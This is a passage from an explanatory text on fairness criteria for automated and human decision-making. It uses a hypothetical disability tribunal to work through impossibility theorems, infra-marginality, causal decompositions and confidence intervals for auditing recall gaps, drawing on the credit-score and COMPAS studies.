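Post-processing can fail badly if the software has already discarded useful information. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs such a case, which is easily adapted to the tribunal. Half of all applicants are entitled. Nearly all members of one group are entitled and nearly all members of the other are not, so guessing from group membership alone is right 95% of the time. A medical test is right 90% of the time. Software that minimizes errors and outputs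 only yes or no will ignore the test, grant every claim from one group and refuse every claim from the other. Anyone who later corrects these decisions, knowing only the output and the group, can equalize recall only by treating everyone alike, and will be wrong half the time. A rule based on the medical test would have given 90% recall in both groups.

The alternative is to impose the constraint during training, by searching for the most accurate model among those with nearly equal true positive rates. Woodworth and colleagues recommend doing this and then correcting the remaining gap with fresh data. They study equalized odds and prove that finding the best yes-or-no classifier under that constraint is computationally hard in general, so they also propose a weaker condition that is easier to satisfy.

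Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, likewise give up exact equality. They propose minimising a weighted sum of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other. To set the weights, the system's designers must state how much worse one kind of error is than the other. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) develops group thresholds that let users adjust the balance between accuracy and equality after training.

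Exact equality is often impossible even in the data at hand. If one group has two entitled people and the other has three, recall can be 0%, 50% or 100% in the first group and 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% in the second, so the rates match only when the tribunal accepts all the entitled people or none. Equal rates in a larger sample don't guarantee equal rates in the population. Woodworth and colleagues give a formula for a sample size large enough to distinguish, at a chosen confidence level, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds from one with a gap of a given size. For a gap of 10 percentage points, 95% confidence and the tribunal's mix of applicants, the formula gives about 83,000 cases. A sample this large is sufficient but not necessary, and a test designed for a particular dataset may need far fewer cases.

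Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, present an algorithm that chooses a separate threshold for each of two groups. An organisation sets a maximum false positive rate and a maximum gap in recall between the groups, and the thresholds meet both limits in the population with high probability. Within those limits, the algorithm is designed to accept as many qualified people as possible. For a tribunal, this would limit the share of unentitled applicants who receive the benefit, but recall might have to fall to meet that limit.

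### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues measured the cost of several criteria using 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003. They compared four racial groups, labelled Asian, white, Hispanic and black. Anyone who left a debt unpaid for 90 days or more on any account over the next 18 to 24 months counted as a defaulter. The favourable label was not defaulting.

A hypothetical lender makes money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, which matched a common cutoff score of 620. For this lender, a loan to a defaulter costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning away a good borrower. The most profitable policy sets a separate threshold for each race, at the score where 82% of that group's members do not default. The table shows how much of that profit remains under other rules.

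| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone (race-blind) | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Under the race-blind rule, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage. Equality of opportunity removed it at a cost of 7.2% of the profit, less than a quarter of the cost of demographic parity.

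Equalized odds cost the lender more than equality of opportunity because the scores were most accurate for white borrowers. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates, so the lender had to classify everyone as poorly as the group hardest to predict. Under equality of opportunity, the lender could keep using the more accurate predictions for white borrowers, but minority defaulters were then more likely to get loans than white defaulters.

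Equality of opportunity never costs a lender more than equalized odds on the same data, because any classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equality of opportunity. The size of the difference is specific to this study, since it depends on the lender's costs, the accuracy of the 2003 scores and the definition of default as default on any account. At the cutoff, the chance of default was 18% on any account but only about 2% on an individual new loan. Lost profit is also a poor guide to the harm from errors in court, where wrongful detention or a crime by a released defendant matters most.

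### The error-rate identity

The costs so far come from imperfect predictions and the weights on different errors. A separate limit comes from arithmetic. Let a group have n members and a base rate p, and write TPR, FPR and PPV for its true positive rate, false positive rate and precision. The group contains pn entitled people and (1 − p)n others, so

true positives = TPR × pn

false positives = FPR × (1 − p)n

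By the definition of precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive, which gives

FPR × (1 − p)n = TPR × pn × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)n leaves the identity from Chouldechova that appeared with the worked example:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In the original example, group A has a base rate of 1/2, precision of 8/9 and recall of 80%. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 1/8 × 80% = 10%, which matches the table. Group B has a base rate of 1/4, precision of 2/3 and recall of 60%. The formula gives 1/3 × 1/2 × 60% = 10%, which also matches the table.

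If two groups have different base rates but the same recall and precision, only the factor p/(1 − p) differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ in the same proportion. Chouldechova identified this conflict between predictive parity and equalized odds, which cannot both hold when base rates differ, except in special cases. One such case is a tribunal that never makes a wrongful grant. Its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, and its recall can be equal across groups even if it misses some valid claims. Another is a tribunal with zero recall, which accepts no entitled applicant.

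The identity allows equality of opportunity and predictive parity to hold together. If the tribunal accepts 80 entitled people and 20 others in A, and 40 entitled people and 10 others in B, recall and precision are both 80% in each group. The false positive rate is 20% in A and 6.7% in B, a three-to-one ratio that follows from the base rates. *Maximal Fairness* (Defrance and De Bie, 2023) proves more generally that any two of seven common criteria can hold together over a range of unequal base rates. Some sets of three are also possible, but no larger set is.

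These results describe possible confusion matrices, but a tribunal may be unable to achieve them with the available evidence unless it makes deliberate mistakes. With the scores in the first table, precision at 60% recall is 95% in A and 67% in B. To lower A's precision to 67% at the same recall, the tribunal would have to make 30 wrongful grants in A instead of three. Better evidence about B would be a much less wasteful way to meet both criteria.

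The conflict appears in COMPAS risk scores from Broward County, Florida. Chouldechova analysed 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, whose recidivism rates were 51% and 39%. She found that the score satisfied predictive parity, meaning equal precision for high-risk ratings, at cutoffs of 4 or higher. If the score also detected the same share of reoffenders in each group, the false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk) would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. When release is treated as the positive decision, this means a lower true positive rate for Black defendants, because a smaller share of those who would not reoffend would be released. The false positive rates could be equalised while keeping equal precision, but the share of reoffenders rated high risk would then have to be about 1.6 times as high among white defendants as among Black defendants.

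### What the theorem about scores forbids

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that a score can meet three conditions together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The first condition is that the score is calibrated in each group, in the stricter sense that scores equal actual frequencies. The second is that people with the positive label have the same average score in each group, and the third is that people with the negative label do too.

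The tribunal's base rates show why. The average of a calibrated score equals the base rate, which is 0.5 in A and 0.25 in B. Write m₁ for the average score of entitled people and m₀ for that of the others, and assume that both averages are the same in A and B. Then

0.5m₁ + 0.5m₀ = 0.5

0.25m₁ + 0.75m₀ = 0.25

The only solution is m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0. Every entitled person must score 1 and everyone else must score 0, so the score makes no errors.

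The theorem is about average scores, so it restricts grants and refusals less than people often assume. Equality of opportunity is always compatible with a calibrated score if the tribunal may use a different threshold for each group. Even a single threshold can sometimes give equalized odds. According to *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a set of decisions can come from some calibrated score with a single threshold exactly when, in every group, precision is at least as high as the threshold and the share of refusals that are correct exceeds 1 minus the threshold.

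In the version of the worked example where the tribunal finds ten more entitled people in B, recall is 80% and the false positive rate is 10% in both groups. Precision is 89% in A and 73% in B, and 82% of refusals are correct in A and 93% in B, so a cutoff of 0.5 passes the test. The score could be 0.89 for people approved in A and 0.18 for those refused, and 0.73 and 0.07 for the same groups in B. The decisions satisfy equalized odds, but entitled people have an average score of 0.75 in A and 0.60 in B. The theorem makes such a difference unavoidable in one class or the other.

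A designer can equalize one of these averages and keep the score calibrated. However, *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that if nobody can improve the predictions for the worse-served group, the designer must withhold information about people in the other group. In this example, the software would replace the scores of a random 61% of applicants in A with the base rate of 0.5. Entitled people's scores would then average 0.60 in both groups, but most applicants in A would have a score that wasn't based on their medical records. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that choosing either calibration or equal error rates may be better in practice.

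### Recent work on combining criteria

Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. A group with base rate p has a grant rate of p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both TPR and FPR are equal across groups, the gap in grant rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With a true positive rate of 80%, a false positive rate of 10% and base rates 25 points apart, grant rates differ by 17.5 points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if entitled and unentitled people have the same chance of a grant, which makes the decisions useless. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, reach this result in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. They note that legal frameworks often use demographic parity because it needs no target label, and they recommend checking base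 rates before relying on it.

Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, use a stronger form of predictive parity, which also requires that refusals be wrong equally often in each group. Applying a single threshold to a calibrated score usually violates this requirement. Among the decisions that satisfy it, their algorithm can find either the most accurate ones or those closest to equalized odds, and the two often perform similarly.

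Exact equality may be more than a court or regulator needs. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that small tolerances make many combinations of fairness criteria possible, and they support this with experiments on five real datasets. The identity shows that this is more plausible when base rates are similar or precision is high. With recall and precision of 80% in both groups, base rates of 50% and 45% give false positive rates of 20% and 16%, which many people would accept as close. Base rates of 50% and 25% give false positive rates of 20% and 6.7%. Raising precision to 95% lowers these to 4.2% and 1.4%, a gap of less than three percentage points, although unentitled people in A are still three times as likely to succeed.

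Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that their three conditions can hold approximately only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) object that the analysis by Bell and colleagues assumes classifiers that can produce any pattern of decisions. Jiang and Dobriban's method is limited to error rates that an existing score can achieve. It picks a suitable point in the region under each group's ROC curve and reaches it by choosing randomly between thresholds. On COMPAS and an income dataset, it approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together while changing few predictions.

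*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that people's behaviour is fixed. If people respond to the consequences of a classification, changing those consequences can remove the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity. This could apply to conduct such as repaying a loan, but it helps little with disability, which applicants do not choose.

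Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that, even when base rates are equal, a classifier can satisfy every criterion on a finite list and still violate another one, as long as the two groups' data differ in any way. Passing a test for equal recall, or a dozen similar tests, therefore does not show that no difference remains. But the theorem treats every difference between the groups' data as a possible violation. If applicants in A are older on average than those in B, that difference will violate some criterion, even though the tribunal may have done nothing wrong if the benefit depends on age.

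## Mathematical results: why a recall gap does not identify discrimination

### Two tribunals with identical statistics

An auditor who finds a recall gap cannot always tell from decisions, target labels and group memberships whether the tribunal discriminated, however many cases the auditor collects. Hardt and colleagues proved this by describing two decision-makers who work in very different ways but produce identical statistics.

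The proof also applies to a legal claim. Suppose the state compensates workers who have a lung disease caused by dust. The disease is more common in group A because more of its members worked in shipyards. A biopsy later establishes who was ill, so the target label is reliable.

One tribunal relies on chest X-rays. The reading depends only on whether the person is ill, so X-rays are equally informative in both groups. Because the disease is more common in A, the tribunal raises the reading for members of A and lowers it for members of B. Two people with the same X-ray can get different decisions because of their group. Hardt and colleagues call such an adjusted score "profiling" in a sense, and note that a close proxy for group, such as the language spoken at home, could have the same effect.

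The other tribunal has no X-rays, so it uses work records that show how much dust each person inhaled. In this example, exposure alone determines the chance of illness. The tribunal ignores group membership, so everyone with the same exposure gets the same decision. Members of A succeed more often because more of them had high exposure.

To write the two cases as formulas, let g be 1 for members of A and −1 for members of B, and let y be 1 for people who are ill and −1 for people who are not. Half of all applicants belong to each group. For the X-ray tribunal,

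P(Y = y | G = g) = 1/(1 + e^(−2gy))

X-ray reading = y + noise

score = X-ray reading + g

The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For the exposure tribunal, the score is simply the person's exposure x, measured on a suitable scale. In group g, exposure follows a mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1. One has its centre at g + 1 and a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−2g)), and the other has its centre at g − 1 and the remaining weight. The chance of illness is

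P(Y = y | x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2yx))

The proof compares the two tribunals in two steps, starting with the distribution of scores within each group. At the X-ray tribunal, a member of group g scores g + 1 plus noise if ill and g − 1 plus noise if healthy. The share of the group that is ill is 1/(1 + e^(−2g)). Within each group, the scores therefore have the same distribution as exposure at the other tribunal.

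Before the X-ray, the odds that a member of group g is ill are e^(2g). A reading of r multiplies those odds by e^(2r), giving e^(2(g + r)), or e raised to twice the score. The odds of illness at each score are the same at the exposure tribunal, so the joint distribution of score, illness and group is identical in the two cases.

If each tribunal grants every claim that is more likely than not to be valid, both produce these figures:

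| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 88% | 12% |
| True positive rate | 98% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 2% |
| Precision | 94% | 75% |

An oblivious test must give both tribunals the same result, so switching to another oblivious criterion doesn't help distinguish them. For example, both scores are calibrated, so the tribunal that adjusts its readings by group passes a calibration test.

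The best score that satisfies equalized odds is also the same in both cases: the original score minus g. This restores the unadjusted reading at the X-ray tribunal, while at the exposure tribunal it subtracts a point from the score of every member of A and adds one to the score of every member of B. With a cutoff of zero, recall becomes 84% in both groups. But the exposure tribunal would now require an 88% chance of illness from members of A and only a 12% chance from members of B. The correction therefore removes unequal treatment at the X-ray tribunal but introduces it at the exposure tribunal, where Hardt and colleagues call it "corrective discrimination".

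Reading the files may not be enough to identify discrimination either. Hardt and colleagues show that a dataset recording the group, the X-ray reading and the exposure can fit both causal accounts. The auditor also has to know what the numbers mean and how the tribunal used them.

Hardt and colleagues therefore warn that neither passing nor failing their test conclusively shows whether a classifier is fair. They recommend using the test to find and measure concerns that need further scrutiny. In their view, resolving those concerns is "ultimately impossible without substantial domain-specific investigation".

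### Infra-marginality

The base rates in the lung disease example are very different, but a single rule can also produce a recall gap when base rates are equal. Suppose a tribunal follows the rule "grant if the probability of entitlement is at least 50%" and its probabilities are accurate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger files | 100 at 0.9 | 100 at 0.6 |
| Weaker files | 100 at 0.1 | 100 at 0.4 |
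| Entitled applicants | 90 + 10 = 100 | 60 + 40 = 100 |
| Entitled applicants who receive a grant | 90 | 60 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |

The tribunal grants the 100 stronger claims in each group, so even demographic parity holds. The recall gap is 30 percentage points because the files in A distinguish entitled from unentitled applicants much better than the files in B do. Hedden's coin example has the same structure, but he used it to ask whether unequal recall is unfair. An auditor, by contrast, wants to know what standard the tribunal applied, and can infer very little about that from the gap.

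The tribunal could even have been biased against A. If it had required an 80% probability that a claim was valid from members of A and 50% from members of B, it would have made the same 400 decisions. Suppose ten more applicants join A, each with a 70% chance of having a valid claim. The biased tribunal refuses all ten, although it would have accepted them if they had belonged to B. Seven of them are entitled, so recall in A falls to 90 out of 107, or 84%. That is still far above the 60% in B, although the tribunal holds A to the stricter standard.

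Economists and statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. The margin consists of the cases where a small change in the standard would alter the decision. Recall averages over all entitled people, and most of them may be far from the margin.

The problem is well known from research on police searches. One common test compares how often police search drivers from each group, and another compares how often those searches find something. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives an invented example in which police search blue drivers when the chance of finding something is at least 25%, but red drivers only when it is at least 30%. This discriminates against blue drivers, yet both tests suggest discrimination against red drivers. The paper proposes estimating the thresholds, which requires a statistical model of how suspicion varies within each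 group.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018, revised 2023), Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues make a general argument against requiring equal error rates. They hold that common legal and economic ideas of discrimination concern whether everyone faces the same standard. If each kind of mistake does the same harm whoever it affects, a single threshold on accurate probabilities also gives each person the best decision the evidence allows. But such a threshold will usually produce unequal error rates, because any two social groups are likely to have different distributions of probabilities. If their base rates differ, these distributions must differ too, whatever evidence the decision-maker uses, because a group's average true probability equals its base rate.

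The 2023 version turns this into a theorem. For almost every pair of smooth risk distributions, no policy that makes the best decision for each person gives the two groups equal false positive rates. Swapping the positive and negative labels gives the same result for recall. Exceptions exist, but a tiny change in either group's distribution can break the equality.

Screening for diabetes illustrates this in a setting where the decision-maker and the patient want the same thing. In US survey data, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had the disease. If doctors tested everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they would test 79% of the Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of the white Americans without it. Equalizing those rates would mean skipping some higher-risk patients and testing some lower-risk ones.

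The 2018 version applies the argument to defendants in Broward County, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. Suppose a court detains everyone whose estimated risk is at least 25%. Among people who would not be rearrested, a smaller share of Black defendants than white defendants would go free, so recall for release would be lower for Black defendants. The optimal thresholds that equalize recall are 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. The court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk.

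These data also show that a court could satisfy the criterion by discarding evidence, although Hardt and colleagues claim that it encourages decision-makers to collect better evidence. Corbett-Davies and Goel measured predictive quality by the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. This chance was 76% for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, so poorer predictions do not explain the gap. Corbett-Davies and Goel then made the scores for Black defendants steadily less informative by giving high-risk and low-risk people the same average score. The two groups' rates became equal when the measure had fallen to 57%, only slightly above the 50% expected from random scores.

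Recall can also change when different people enter the system. Suppose 100 defendants from one group would not commit a violent offence, and the court releases 60 of them. Prosecutors then start charging members of that group with minor drug offences. This brings in another 100 people who pose no danger, and the court releases them all. Recall rises from 60% to 80%, although the court still wrongly detains the same 40 people and the new prosecutions may have harmed the group.

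### Weak evidence as an injustice

A defender of equal recall can accept these calculations and still object to the 30-point gap, for the reason given in the burden-of-uncertainty argument. If better medical examinations made the files in B as informative as those in A, the same rule would give 90% recall in both groups, and 30 more entitled people in B would receive the benefit. The gap therefore measures how much recall B loses because its evidence is weaker, and it may be unjust that B's evidence is weaker.

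Corbett-Davies and Goel accept part of this reply. They describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants, who mostly live in postcodes with high default rates. The bank estimates risk from postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can apply one threshold to everyone. It still discriminates, because it refuses creditworthy people it could have identified from information it already had. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

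Both sides can therefore agree that a tribunal discriminates if it deliberately ignores useful medical reports about members of B. They are more likely to disagree when nobody has collected those reports, because the recall figures do not show who should have collected them.

Better evidence would satisfy both sides. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) uses "infra-marginality" in a somewhat different sense, to mean how far a classifier's decisions depart from those that one fair threshold on the true probabilities would give. It proves that highly accurate classifiers depart little from those decisions, both overall and within each group. It therefore suggests improving accuracy for the group where it is lowest, which can lead to fairer decisions than requiring equal accuracy. Improving accuracy also avoids the problem in the Broward County experiment,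 where making predictions worse produced equality.

### Equal recall can hide unequal treatment

A tribunal can also discriminate without creating any recall gap. Suppose an asylum tribunal considers 100 people from each of two groups, all entitled to protection. Some have identity documents, which are equally reliable in both groups.

| Entitled applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to those with documents | 45 of 50 (90%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
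| Grants to those without documents | 25 of 50 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All grants | 70 of 100 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Recall is 70% in both groups, so equality of opportunity holds. But the tribunal treats people with documents worse if they belong to B. Overall recall hides this disadvantage because more members of B than of A have documents, and documents help in both groups. If the tribunal applied A's 90% rate to B's members with documents, 72 of the 80 would succeed and recall in B would be 82%.

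The unequal treatment denies protection to 12 people who are entitled to it. Ending it would create a recall gap of 12 points in favour of B. An auditor who looked only at overall recall would find no problem while the tribunal was discriminating and would report one after it had stopped.

### Comparing recall among similar cases

An obvious repair is to divide the cases into strata by the factors the law allows the tribunal to weigh, and to compare recall within each stratum. If L stands for those legitimate factors, the criterion becomes

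P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, L = l, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, L = l, G = b)

for every value l. In the asylum example, this comparison finds the 15-point gap among people with documents.

The strata must capture everything relevant, or infra-marginality recurs within them. If documents in A were stronger than documents in B, a single standard could produce rates of 90% and 75% without unequal treatment. If the strata do capture everything the tribunal may weigh, the auditor can compare grant rates without the target label, because two people with equivalent files should have the same chance of success whether or not they are truly entitled. But strata this detailed may contain very few cases.

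Deciding which factors belong in L is a harder problem. For example, a second asylum tribunal might accept 90% of entitled people with documents and 50% of those without, whatever their group. In group A, 80 of 100 entitled people have documents, and in group B only 20 of 100 do.

| Entitled applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to those with documents | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
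| Grants to those without documents | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All grants | 82 of 100 (82%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

If documents are a legitimate factor, the tribunal treats similar cases alike and the 24-point gap does not show discrimination. But suppose the government that persecutes members of B also refuses to issue them passports. An auditor who compares only people with the same documents then removes the effect of that persecution from the results. Adjusting for a factor that should not count is an error economists call included-variable bias. The table is the same whether or not documents are a legitimate factor, so the auditor has to decide that question before interpreting it.

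A factor can be legitimate even if it correlates strongly with group membership. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that nearly every feature in common predictive models has some correlation with a protected characteristic, and that using a strongly correlated one may still be acceptable, as with education in hiring.

Graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s are the best-known example of this choice. Women had a lower admission rate overall, but much of the gap disappeared when researchers compared applicants to the same department. *Fair Enough?* (2023) uses the case to show that holding the department fixed measures only the direct effect of sex on admission. A comparison of overall rates also includes the indirect effect through choice of department. People will want to include that effect if they hold the university responsible for the small number of places in the departments women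 chose.

### Splitting a gap by its causes

A more ambitious repair traces the ways group membership becomes linked to a decision. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) develops a method for doing this for differences in the rate of favourable decisions. Their *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, published the same year, extends the method to error rates.

They divide the routes into three kinds, using COMPAS as the example. A direct effect occurs when the classifier uses race itself. An indirect effect passes through something that race influences, such as prior convictions. A spurious effect, in their terms, comes from features such as age that are associated with race but not caused by it.

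A simplified example shows why error rates alone cannot separate these effects. Suppose race, prior convictions and a demographic feature coincide perfectly, so that everyone in one group has the value 1 on all three and everyone in the other has the value 0. The gap in false positive rates would be 100 points whichever of the three a classifier used, although only one of those classifiers would use race itself.

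Their method changes one route at a time. It first computes the recall that entitled members of A would have if the tribunal treated them as members of B but everything else in their files stayed the same. The change from their actual recall is the direct effect. It then gives them the files they would have had as entitled members of B, and the further change in recall is the indirect effect. Any remaining difference in recall from the actual entitled members of B is the spurious effect. The three effects always add up to the whole gap.

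The method detects unequal treatment in the first asylum tribunal even though the groups have equal recall. The table's assumptions are that group membership affects who has documents and that the groups do not differ in any other relevant way.

| Entitled applicants | Recall | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Members of A | 70% | |
| The same people, treated as members of B | 62.5% | −7.5 (direct) |
| The same people, with documents as common as in B | 70% | +7.5 (indirect) |
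| Members of B | 70% | 0 (spurious) |

The size of each part depends on the starting point. Starting with members of B and treating them as members of A raises recall from 70% to 82%, a direct effect of 12 points. Then giving them A's documents brings recall back to 70%. Both calculations show bias against B, but an auditor who reports its size has to say whose cases are the baseline.

Large effects can also cancel each other out. In one simulation, Zhang and Bareinboim found a difference of less than one percentage point in favourable decisions, although the direct and indirect effects were each about 80 points in opposite directions.

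Reducing a gap without looking at its causes can therefore make direct discrimination worse. In another simulation, Zhang and Bareinboim trained a classifier and then retrained it to halve the gap in false positive rates, from 48 points to 24. Accuracy stayed at 90.4%, but the direct effect of group membership grew from 38 points to 62. When they instead required each of the three effects to fall by half, the total gap also fell to 24 points, the direct effect fell to 19, and accuracy was 90.1%.

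The method needs both a causal diagram and data, and even then some effects may be impossible to calculate. Zhang and Bareinboim's formulas cannot recover the direct effect on error rates in their model of COMPAS if the classifier uses prior convictions. They could estimate it only after removing prior convictions. The classifier they then trained to have almost no direct effect was 72.1% accurate, compared with 74.6% for the best classifier with all the features. This is a serious limitation in criminal justice, where the law often allows or requires judges to consider a defendant's record. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies the same three measures to recidivism scores, but looks for a range of possible values where the data do not determine an exact one.

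A tribunal can violate equality of opportunity even when group membership has no causal effect on its decisions. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. According to *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023), whether this requirement matches equal false negative rates, and therefore equal recall, depends on the causal structure. Suppose a benefit depends partly on age, and entitled members of A happen to be older. A tribunal that considers age but ignores group can be counterfactually fair and still have higher recall in A.

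### Which routes are legitimate

Even a complete decomposition does not identify which parts of the gap are discriminatory. Zhang and Bareinboim imagine a lawsuit against a company that hires only people with higher education. More educated people tend to be less religious in this example, so the company hires few believers. The decomposition shows no direct or indirect effect of religion and attributes the whole disparity to the association between religion and education. This supports the company's defence only because Zhang and Bareinboim assume that education is a legitimate requirement. If the job did not require higher education, the same decomposition would show how an unnecessary requirement excluded believers.

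The direct effect is usually the easiest to judge, since the law seldom allows a tribunal to count race against an applicant. Indirect effects are harder. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) points out that the measure of indirect effects does not separate fair effects from unfair ones. At the second asylum tribunal, the whole 24-point gap could be an indirect effect through documents. Calculating that effect exactly would not settle whether the tribunal was entitled to give documents so much weight.

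*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) makes this judgment explicit by having the user list, before the calculation begins, every route that counts as a "business necessity". Effects through any other route must be zero. "Business necessity" is a term from employment law, which has its own test of when an employer can justify a requirement.

Forbidding too many of the routes by which race can influence a decision can make useful decisions impossible. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* shows this for a strict criterion that forbids race from influencing college admission even through test scores, and that must hold separately for each set of observed features. Suppose the applicant with the best chance of admission could have received any test score had they belonged to another race. The criterion requires their average chance of admission across those scores to equal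 their actual chance. Since nobody has a better chance, the average can be that high only if every score gives the same chance. The college must then admit everyone with equal probability, whatever their qualifications.

The same reasoning applies to a disability tribunal if group membership affects medical files and the criterion forbids that effect from influencing decisions. Under similar conditions, the tribunal could comply only by granting every claim, refusing every claim or deciding by lottery. Treating medical evidence as legitimate avoids this result, but the criterion then permits any disparity that arises through the medical files, including one caused by unequal access to doctors.

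## Case records: estimating recall by group

### The estimate and its interval

To estimate a recall gap from case records, an auditor first decides which outcome is favourable and what to use as the target label. For the disability tribunal, the favourable outcome is a grant, and the label could be the conclusion of independent experts who re-examine each file. The auditor drops every case in which the experts find no entitlement, then calculates the share of the remaining cases in each group that received a grant.

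If software makes the decisions, the auditor needs held-out cases, meaning cases that its developers did not use to train it or to set its thresholds. Models usually fit their training cases better than new ones, so recall on the training cases can look too high. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, likewise assume that the audit data are independent of the training data. Their basic estimator for two groups is

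recall gap = (grants to entitled people in A)/(entitled people in A) − (grants to entitled people in B)/(entitled people in B)

In the worked example, this is 80/100 − 30/50, or 20 percentage points.

Another sample of claims from the same tribunal would give a somewhat different gap, so the auditor should also report a confidence interval. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use the standard large-sample interval, called the Wald interval. With r for recall and n for the number of entitled people in each group, the standard error of the gap is

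√(r_A(1 − r_A)/n_A + r_B(1 − r_B)/n_B)

For the tribunal, the standard error of the gap is √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/50), or 8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 4 to 36 points. With half as many cases and the same rates, the gap would still be 20 points, but the interval would run from about −2 to 42. Those data would be compatible with both no gap and a gap of 40 points, so the auditor could not report that the tribunal treats the groups equally.

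The tribunal decided 400 claims, but the calculation uses only the 150 from entitled applicants, which widens the interval. Ferrara and colleagues found wider intervals for equality of opportunity than for demographic parity on the COMPAS data for the same reason. Group B has only 50 entitled applicants and accounts for three quarters of the variance, so an auditor with money to label more cases should spend it on group B. Doubling B's sample would narrow the interval to about 8 to 32 points, while doubling A's would narrow it only to about 5 to 35.

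An auditor who has every claim from one year already knows the gap for that year, provided the labels are right. The interval helps the auditor judge whether the tribunal's practice would produce a gap in other years. It assumes that cases are independent, so it is too narrow if a few officials decided most of the claims and some are much stricter than others. It also does not account for errors in the labels, which collecting more cases would not remove.

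Expert labels are expensive. Gao and Gronsbell reduce the cost by combining a small labelled sample with a large set of unlabelled cases. They use the labelled cases to estimate how likely each unlabelled person is to have the positive label, given the model's score and other recorded facts, and then calculate recall from these probabilities. In audits of health records and medical images, this cut the variance of the estimates by about half. The same reduction would narrow the tribunal's interval to about 9 to 31 points. The method requires the auditor to choose the labelled cases at random, so decisions on appeal would not qualify, because people who appeal differ from people who don't.

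### Small groups and many groups

The Wald interval can fail badly for small groups. If a tribunal grants the claims of all five entitled members of a group, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the group's recall is known exactly. The bootstrap, a common alternative, redraws cases at random from the sample many times and recalculates recall each time. It fails here too, because every redraw from five grants contains only grants.

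For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian method that first treats every possible recall as equally likely, then updates on the data. After five grants in five cases, the 95% interval for the group's recall runs from 54% to almost 100%. They switch to this method whenever either group has fewer than 30 favourable or fewer than 30 unfavourable decisions. The tribunal refused only 20 entitled people in each group, so Ferrara and colleagues would use the Bayesian method for the worked example. It gives nearly the same interval there, about 5 to 35 points.

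Some groups are too small for any method to work. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if 90% of the population receives an unfavourable decision, their test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if every member is refused. Their calculation is for demographic parity, but similar arithmetic applies to recall when a programme reaches only a tenth of the people who qualify.

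Many audits flag any gap above a fixed threshold, such as 10 points, regardless of sample size. Ferrara and colleagues randomly split the COMPAS data into training and test cases 20 times and checked demographic parity each time. For one small group, the fixed threshold indicated a violation in about half of the splits, while their own test gave the same result every time. A fixed threshold can also miss a smaller gap that a large sample clearly establishes.

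Small groups are hard to avoid because comparing broad groups can hide a gap in recall at their intersections. In this invented example, each cell contains 50 entitled applicants.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
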